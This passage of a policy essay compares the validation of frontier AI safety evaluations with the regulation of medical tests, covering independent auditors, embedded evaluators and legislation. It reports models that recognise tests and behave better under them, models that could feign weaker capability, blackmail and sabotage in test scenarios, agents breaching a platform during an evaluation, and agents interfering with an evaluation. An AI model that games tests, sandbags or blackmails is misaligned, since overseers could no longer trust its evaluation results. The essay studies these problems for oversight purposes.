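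The objection is more serious when the score is low. A finding that a model gives novices little help applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers tried. After release, users may connect the model to a scientific database, another model or software that runs for days without supervision, and any of these could make it more helpful. Testers cannot try every combination, which is another reason not to base the decision on a low score alone.

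Medical regulators now face the same difficulty with devices built on general-purpose models. In August 2026 FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate them. According to the law firm Katten, the agency would expect more of devices with greater clinical significance and autonomy, and a device's manufacturer might have to monitor the underlying model as well as its own. The developer of an underlying model could file information about it with the FDA, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any device. Each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The FDA would thus keep authorisation tied to a bounded use by granting it to the device.

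The same paper contains a less familiar idea, which RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls a competency-based approach. Medical schools cannot examine students on every patient they will meet, so they test a sample of knowledge and then watch the students at work. The FDA would have developers run benchmarks first and then confirm the results in clinical use. Exams work for doctors partly because someone who can answer the hard questions can usually do the easy things too, but models are less consistent. In the medical advice trial that Raman and colleagues analysed, models did far better on complete case descriptions than people did with the models' help. The second stage would therefore matter more for a model than for a student.

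For frontier models, the counterpart would be a set of evaluations, each with its own stated use. One would cover help to novices in biology, another help to experts, and others cyberattacks and evading oversight. A developer could use each evaluation to trigger the matching safeguards. A model that scored low on every evaluation could still be dangerous in ways that nobody had thought to test.

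## Who should vouch for evaluations that developers build and run themselves?

Even if a regulator qualified Test E for one use, someone would still have to run it properly on each new model, and that is now usually the company that built the model. Many medical laboratories also design and run their own tests, and Americans have argued for decades about who should check those tests.

### Test kits and laboratory-developed tests

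A hospital laboratory in the United States can buy a PSA kit, whose manufacturer must first satisfy the FDA that the kit works, or it can make its own PSA test. A test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses is called a laboratory-developed test. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025), a briefing for Congress, mentions new strains of infectious disease and the genetics of cancer as typical subjects for these tests.

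The FDA has long held that medical device law covers these tests, but it mostly chose not to enforce that law on them. *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a legal commentary by Papagiannopoulos, explains how the policy began. When Congress passed the device law in 1976, specialists usually made such tests by hand, in small numbers, for a single hospital. Some laboratories now sell complex genetic tests to patients across the country.

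Laboratories operate mainly under a different law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). A federal health agency, or an accrediting body it approves, certifies each laboratory. A doctor or a scientist with a relevant doctorate must direct any laboratory that develops complex tests. The laboratory must also follow strict quality controls, undergo regular inspections and take part in proficiency testing several times a year.

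CLIA does not require a laboratory to show clinical validity. The FDA's lawyers argued in court that CLIA covers how well laboratories perform tests, while the device law covers whether a test's design gives clinically valid results. Under CLIA alone, a laboratory could measure a protein accurately, pass every inspection and sell the test as a way to detect a cancer that the protein doesn't predict.

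### The 2024 rule and the court's decision

On 6 May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end its policy of restraint. The rule added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of a diagnostic product. Over four years, laboratories would have had to start reporting harmful events, then register and label their tests, and finally submit many of them for review before use. The FDA planned to leave some tests largely alone, including most existing ones and those that a health system makes for its own patients when nothing else meets their need.

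The FDA estimated that the rule would affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories, and about 10,000 new tests each year. It expected compliance to cost laboratories more than $1 billion a year, an average of at least $850,000 each.

A trade association and a professional society sued, and on 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, vacated the rule. He held that a "device" is a physical product and that a laboratory test is a professional service. He compared the test to a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, which relies on a device but isn't itself a device. He added that if the FDA had already held this power in 1988, Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA.

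The government did not appeal. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a notice from a professional body that had opposed the rule, reports that the FDA restored the old wording on 19 September 2025. At the start of 2026, laboratory-developed tests were therefore subject to CLIA and state rules, and most if not all of them were outside the FDA's authority. Congress could change this, but earlier bills to do so failed.

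The decision settled only what the law allows the FDA to do. It left open whether the tests are good enough, and the judge did not need to consider whether the rule was sensible.

### Are in-house tests worse?

The best-known evidence against in-house tests comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the FDA let certain laboratories use their own tests after notifying the agency but before it had authorised them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA later found that some of these tests performed badly or had been "poorly validated". The agency found design or validation problems in 82 of the 125 laboratory applications it examined. The share is probably lower in normal times, because these laboratories were working in an emergency and under unfamiliar rules, but nobody knows by how much, since laboratories don't normally have to submit their evidence.

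The same episode supports the laboratories' case, since their tests reached patients quickly. Manufacturers also have little reason to develop a kit for a disease that affects a few hundred people. The FDA accepted part of this argument in 2017, when it outlined a plan that would have exempted tests for rare diseases from most requirements. Laboratories also developed the tests for BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and those tests are now part of standard care.

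In-house tests can also be as accurate as approved ones. Kim and colleagues (2018) compared thousands of proficiency-test results for mutations in three cancer genes. Laboratories were right more than 97% of the time with both their own tests and FDA-approved kits. But these results are evidence of analytical validity. Other researchers had already shown that these mutations matter for treatment, so the laboratories only had to detect them. The case for outside review is much stronger when a laboratory invents both the measurement and the claim about what it means, as the developer of Test E would.

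### Developers as their own laboratories

Most of the evaluations behind release decisions are in-house tests. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. The United States has no equivalent of CLIA for AI to certify a developer's testing staff, inspect their work or send them proficiency samples.

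A developer also has a conflict of interest that a clinical laboratory does not. A laboratory may profit from selling more tests, but it gains nothing if a particular man's PSA reading is low. A developer tests its own product, and a high score on Test E means extra work, delay and filters that annoy customers. The developer also decides how to respond to the score, whereas a laboratory reports its results to a doctor.

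This conflict can distort results without anyone cheating. Suppose a model's true average on Test E is 62, and the basic version of the test gives a score below 60 about 34% of the time. Then suppose three teams in the company each prepare a version with fresh questions, prompts and graders, and the managers find good reasons to prefer the version with the lowest score. The chance that the chosen version's score is below 60 rises to 72%.

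Under CLIA, regulators check whether a laboratory can get the right answer and mostly assume that it wants to. When a developer runs its own evaluations, someone also needs to check its choices, such as which run to count and when to stop testing.

### Approving the evaluation

A regulator could review Test E itself, as the FDA reviews a kit or qualifies a biomarker. This remedy addresses predictive validity most directly, because the regulator would ask for evidence of it.

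Release decisions depend on far fewer than 79,000 evaluations, so the laboratories' complaint about the volume of work has less force here. Slow review would be a bigger problem than it is for laboratories, because the FDA took 23 months to review the full evidence on GLDH and the specimen statement for Test E expires after six months. Approval also wouldn't ensure that a company ran the test well, and poor elicitation could still produce a reassuring score.

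### Accrediting the evaluator

The CLIA approach is to check the people and their methods, then let them choose and update their tests. Two proposals from 2026 would bring something like it to AI.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want private auditors to verify companies' safety claims using confidential information. The auditors would look at the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions, because a model can do harm before release. An accreditation programme would certify auditors by specialty. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies, would supervise them and could revoke their accreditation.

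Brundage and colleagues propose giving each audit one of four assurance levels. They describe level 1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, as the peak of current practice. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with auditors getting deeper access and relying less on the company's word. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

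A similar idea is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed body of experts that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an IVO record its questions, methods and evidence needs before testing begins, and justify any later change. That would prevent the developer in the example from choosing among three versions of Test E. If a company refused to hand over information, an arbitrator would settle the dispute. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding data.

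An IVO's finding, like a biomarker's qualification, would apply only to a stated version and use. Kalkar and colleagues also object that most plans cover only catastrophic risks from the largest developers, although hospitals and employers that use AI need evidence too.

It is hard for evaluators to stay independent when the company they are checking pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a common fund. But few people have the skills, and many of them share friends, former employers and opinions with the staff they would be checking. Both groups include people from organisations that do this work, so some of them would gain if governments required it.

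Accreditation would leave the same gap as CLIA, because a well-run evaluation can still lack predictive validity. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by asking auditors to set their own criteria and check that tests measure what they are meant to. The auditors would still need uplift studies to check the tests against.

### Putting outsiders inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators usually got access to a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. According to Apollo, a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but the timing of the incident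 supports its argument.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders "employee-like" access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

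OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. The table compares the METR team's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
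| Limits on publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor may still disclose | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether it mattered to the findings | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether its limits affected the conclusions |

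Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own alignment tests and assess how well they capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each reviewer. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

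METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall, but says it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

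Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

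### How much can the public see?

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic's terms have loosened since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic removed nothing. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has no veto under the October arrangement.

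Redactions can still remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information removed could help rival developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's but not as good as seeing the evidence.

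The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. In an August report, Anthropic assessed the danger from models that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the published report would have had much less basis for challenging Anthropic on the threshold.

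Embedded assessors can check things that a reviewer of Test E's paperwork would never see, such as whether the company tested the right version of the model and what it did with the score. But they cannot stop a release, and they are there at the company's invitation. Comparing companies is also hard when each negotiates its own terms. METR partly avoided this problem in an exercise that began in February, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

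Of the three remedies, accreditation and embedding could start soonest, because neither requires proof that a particular score predicts harm. They would also help produce that proof if the outsiders could publish enough of their findings. A regulator could then approve the few evaluations used to decide the most serious questions.

### State laws and bills in Congress

Some states have begun to require or organise outside checks. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. California's law of September 2026 lets the state designate IVOs but does not require any company to use one. Connecticut will select up to five IVOs for a pilot, and companies that pass may use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has ordered a study.

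Congress had passed no equivalent by early December 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. Under the bill, a federal AI centre would also develop evaluation frameworks and standards, which is the closest any of the proposals comes to approving the evaluations themselves.

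*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares a revised version of that bill with two rival bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
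| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would give the government the strongest control over releases, comparable to the FDA's control over new drugs. But the regulator would have to decide which scores justify refusing a model, probably before anyone had completed the uplift studies that could show what those scores mean.

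## Where does the comparison with medical tests break down?

Any body that vouched for an AI evaluation would be using methods designed for medical tests. Those methods assume that a blood sample cannot notice it is being tested, that prostate cancer will be much the same next year, and that researchers can check a test on thousands of unrelated patients. Frontier models differ on all of these points. Medicine has good ways to handle some of these differences, because microbes also change and laboratories also have reasons to prepare for a test. It offers much less help with small samples of related models, scores that nobody can explain, and disasters too dangerous to observe.

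### Models that recognise a test

Researchers measure this ability by showing a model transcripts and asking which come from evaluations and which from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested models on 1,000 transcripts, and the best area under the ROC curve was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, many of them newer, and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. A model with a score of 0.89, shown one test and one real conversation, would pick out the test about 89% of the time. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

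These scores measure what a model can do when asked, which is probably more than it notices unprompted. A model may also recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which the two abilities varied independently.

It is harder to establish whether recognition changes behaviour. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), the refusal rate was 63.3% when the model's reasoning mentioned a test and 36.3% when it did not. But the most blatant requests may both look like tests and invite refusal, which would produce a gap even if awareness had no effect. Experiments that change what the model believes avoid this problem, and their results conflict:

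- *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Telling the models that each prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them.
- The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the result tentative, and it comes from one artificial task.
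- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models handled warnings and restrictions *worse* in tests than in comparable real work. Telling the models about the test made no significant difference. Telling them what it was for did: the right purpose and a wrong one shifted their success rates substantially in opposite directions.
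- Knecht and colleagues, whom *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites, added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models. The effect on the models' answers was small at most.

The effect therefore depends on the model and on the purpose it infers for the test, so evaluators cannot apply a standard correction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. The misbehaviour rate measured in an evaluation would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. Running the evaluation more times would make this estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 10%.

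Models often recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading their reasoning doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. In every one, a simple detector that read internal activity could tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of the models' responses to a test of honesty contained no sign that they recognised it as a test. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model was "significant, and not always verbalized".

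Anthropic's internal measurements suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report which way the choices went or how much they changed. An earlier Anthropic report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, did give a direction. Suppressing one internal signal of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour, so ordinary audits had probably made the model it covered look somewhat better than it was.

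Agents have also interfered with an evaluation itself, as Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports.

### Why a low score depends on cooperation

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a one-sided limit on tests that observe only behaviour. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can draw has what it needs to imitate a weaker model, much as a strong chess player can play like a beginner, and the evaluator can't detect a perfect imitation. Behaviour can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but it can show that the model lacks one only if the model isn't imitating a weaker one.

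The proof shows that such an imitation is possible in principle, but it might be too hard for a real model. Still, a company that treats a low score as evidence of safety assumes that the model tried. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

Under the specimen statement for Test E, a low score is already not enough to justify omitting the safeguards. Mahran's result gives a second reason for that rule. The statement relied on outside specialists to check the elicitation by trying to raise the score, but a model that was deliberately underperforming might also underperform for them.

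Patients and bacteria can also behave differently during a medical test than outside it. Someone seeking compensation for hearing loss may pretend not to hear quiet tones, so audiologists can use electrodes on the scalp to measure the brain's response to sound. Some staphylococcus bacteria appear treatable with the antibiotic clindamycin in a standard laboratory test but become resistant during treatment. Technicians detect them by placing a second antibiotic, erythromycin, near the clindamycin, which triggers the resistance. Both methods rely on knowledge of how hearing and resistance work. Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity, but they understand it less well. In Heidari's study, the internal signal was almost useless for predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

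The closest medical counterpart to a model that recognises a test is a laboratory whose staff recognise a proficiency sample. They may take extra care over it, so some drug-testing programmes have disguised proficiency samples as ordinary specimens. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a similar method from OpenAI. Researchers take real conversations with a recent model, remove identifying details, and have the new model continue from the same starting point.

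This is a good answer for everyday behaviour, but it has two limits. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get the conversations, because they are private. Ordinary conversations also seldom contain the extreme situations that safety tests are designed to create. Bengio and colleagues therefore want research on evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

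### Training towards the test

A developer can change a model until it passes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, show what can go wrong. They used fictional scenarios in which a model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples:

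| Added training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 test-like cases in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar cases in which it also explains its ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises users on ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Training on the advice conversations did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest test-like set. A developer who saw only the fall from 22% to 1% could not have known whether the fix was narrow or broad. Doctors were misled in the same way by drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but did not save patients.

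Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, received some of the test-like training. Anthropic later declined to publish Haiku 4.5's full results on these scenarios because both models had often remarked that they were being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). The training may have taught them to recognise the scenarios as well as to behave well in them, but the scenarios were also very similar to one another and may simply have been easy to spot.

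Training towards a test can work when the test closely resembles real use. After incidents with a model that worked for long periods on its own, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new evaluations from the failures. It found that improving the model's results on these evaluations also led to safer behaviour in production. Kutasov and colleagues also consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known trick.

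A developer can guard against a narrow fix by training on one evaluation and testing the model on another that it has never trained on. Kutasov's separate audits served this purpose. But keeping the second evaluation out of the training data becomes harder once a regulator has qualified it.

### Can a qualified evaluation stay secret?

Qualification makes a tool available to everyone, and regulators publish their reasons so that others can judge whether a new use fits. A document about Test E as detailed as the EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH would soon end up in developers' training data.

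Even describing an evaluation without revealing its questions might change the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Deckenbach and colleagues, who found that what models learn about evaluations during training may make them act more safely, even when they never mention a test. Kutasov's experiments avoided this problem because both models had already been pretrained on large amounts of text when Anthropic published the scenarios.

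Proficiency testing can use a public method and still keep its samples secret, because the organisers send new ones each round. Similarly, a regulator could publish Test E's context of use, its validation studies and some retired questions, while an independent body kept the current questions secret.

The body would need a large supply of questions, because it should never give the same developer a question twice. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can record every question, so the body should assume that each test reveals the questions in it. Suppose the body has 1,500 questions and draws 150 at random for each test. A developer's second test would then contain about 15 questions from its first. If training had taught the model to score zero on those 15, a score of 60 would fall to 54, just under the cut-off of 55.

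Keeping test samples secret largely resolves the conflict between publishing a method and hiding the answers. But a model that has read about a test may still recognise its style, and preventing that would also require disguising the test.

### Models change faster than regulators work

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. At that pace, it would release about nine more models during a review that took 23 months, as the FDA's review of GLDH did.

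Microbiologists have worked with changing targets for decades. To find out whether an antibiotic will work, a laboratory grows the patient's bacteria in rising concentrations of the drug and notes the lowest concentration that stops their growth. It then compares this number with a threshold, called a breakpoint, which an expert committee sets and reviews every year. In 2010, as resistant strains spread, the main American committee cut the limit for calling *E. coli* and its relatives susceptible to the drug meropenem from 4 milligrams per litre to 1. The measurement stayed the same, so a laboratory could apply the new limit to old results.

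The same arrangement would suit Test E. A committee could meet every six months, review the latest uplift studies and adjust the cut-off. If novices had begun to get real help from models that scored 50, perhaps because they now had better tools, the committee could lower the cut-off from 55 to 45. Developers would then know at once which of their current models needed more safeguards.

A revision helps only if people adopt it. Many American laboratories kept using the old meropenem limit for years, partly because the makers of automated testing machines needed clearance for the new one. To avoid a similar delay, the committee's decisions on Test E would have to take effect without a new review each time.

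Influenza vaccines show how regulators can approve a process and let the content change. Each February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter. Manufacturers use an already licensed process to make vaccines with those strains, and regulators don't require a new trial to show that each year's version prevents illness. A regulator could similarly qualify the procedure for writing and checking Test E's questions, then accept new sets of questions without repeating the whole qualification.

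The vaccine can still work poorly in a particular year. In the United States it prevented about 60% of the illness it targets in the winter of 2010–11, but only 19% in 2014–15, when the main circulating strain had drifted from the one in the vaccine. Health agencies know this because researchers measure effectiveness every winter. Test E would need uplift studies just as regularly, or no one would notice when a version became outdated.

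When a manufacturer changes a medical test, it often does a bridging study, in which a laboratory runs the old and new versions on the same stored samples. AI developers have an advantage here because stored models don't deteriorate as frozen blood does. Evaluators could run both versions of Test E on a dozen old models. If the new version scored five points lower on average, they could lower the cut-off by five points. But bridging shows only that the two versions agree on old models, so evaluators would still need separate evidence for the newest model.

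Together, these practices address most of the objection about speed. They don't remove the delay before the first good uplift study of a new kind of model, and Bengio and colleagues warn that capabilities are improving faster than researchers' ability to measure them.

### Few models, most of them related

A company builds each model with much of the data, methods and staff that produced the last one. If Test E is wrong about one of its models, it will probably be wrong about the next for the same reason. Statisticians handle this by calculating how many independent cases a sample is worth:

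Effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

n is the number of models, m is the number from each company, and ρ is the correlation between Test E's errors on two models from the same company. The table assumes that ρ is 0.5 and that Test E made no errors. The last column uses the exact form of the rule of three.

| Models checked | Effective number | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
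| 40 unrelated models | 40 | 7% |
| 8 from each of 5 companies | 8.9 | 29% |
| 1 from each of 10 companies | 10 | 26% |

Researchers would learn slightly more from ten models built by ten companies than from 40 models built by five. Hospitals similarly count only the first sample of a given bacterium from each patient when they calculate how common antibiotic resistance is. But a hospital can wait for more patients, whereas few companies build frontier models, and they learn from the same published research.

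Some evidence suggests that differences between model families matter. Li and colleagues found that the questions that best revealed one model's awareness of being tested could work poorly on another. All the models they compared also judged transcripts from Claude models to be more like real use than transcripts from other families. A validation study that covered only one company's models might therefore provide little evidence about other companies' models.

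Close relationships between models do help in one way, because older models are a better guide to the next one in the same family. Anthropic's *Risk Report* cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in new ones. It also notes the main weakness of this argument, which is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

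Medicine has no real remedy for this shortage, though pooling results across companies would help.

### What links the score to the danger?

Biologists can usually explain why a biomarker should work. For example, doctors had a biological reason to expect GLDH to distinguish liver damage from muscle damage before any trial confirmed it. This knowledge also helps explain why a marker fails in some cases, as bone density did with fluoride.

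There is no comparable account of why a model that scores 60 on Test E should help a novice in a laboratory. The problem is worse for deception. Smith and colleagues point out that planned deception and a trained reflex may have little in common inside a model, so a detector that catches one perfectly might miss the other.

Researchers have made some progress in explaining particular behaviours. Kutasov and colleagues considered three reasons why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in test scenarios: the training meant to make them helpful and harmless had rewarded something bad, the effects of other training had carried over, or the safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats, while the scenarios required a model to use tools. Adding tools to the training exercises reduced the misbehaviour, even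 though the tools were useless for the tasks. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it had reverted to behaving like the AI characters in the text it was first trained on.

With an explanation like this, evaluators know to look for the next failure in situations that safety training has left out. But the explanation covers one type of behaviour in one generation of models, and evaluators can't yet use it to predict from a new model's score how that model will behave.

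Doctors use some markers that they cannot fully explain. For example, people whose red blood cells vary more in size are more likely to die within a few years, and nobody is sure why. A convincing mechanism can also mislead, as it did with extra heartbeats. So Test E could still be qualified without a known mechanism, but the decision would have to depend almost entirely on direct evidence. Each new kind of model would also need fresh evidence, because there would be no known mechanism to justify applying the old results to it.

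### Outcomes that nobody can observe safely

Microbiologists can revise a breakpoint after seeing which patients recover. Nobody can check Test E this way, because the best reference standard would be a series of biological attacks. Any evaluation is harder to validate without a reference standard.

The problem also affects tests of behaviour. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that to show a test scenario is realistic, researchers have to compare how a model acts in it with how it acts in real use. Developers have plenty of records of ordinary use but none of a model with the chance to cause a catastrophe, and they can't create such a chance to collect them.

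The FDA has faced this difficulty with smallpox. The disease no longer exists in nature, and researchers cannot infect people with it. A 2002 rule lets the agency approve treatments in such cases based on animal evidence and safety trials in healthy people. The agency used the rule to approve tecovirimat in 2018, after the drug had saved monkeys and rabbits infected with related viruses. The rule normally requires results in more than one species and a reasonable understanding of how the disease harms the body and how the drug prevents that harm.

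Uplift studies use the same strategy when they substitute harmless laboratory tasks for dangerous ones. But the FDA trusts animal results partly because scientists understand the biology that animals and people share. AI evaluators have no such understanding of how a harmless task relates to an attack. Even with that understanding, animal results may not carry over to people. In later trials in people with mpox, a disease related to smallpox but usually milder, tecovirimat did not heal sores faster than a placebo.

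Less serious incidents can provide some of the missing evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Investigators can check whether earlier tests gave any warning of such incidents, but any estimate of how often a minor failure would grow into a catastrophe still depends on judgement.
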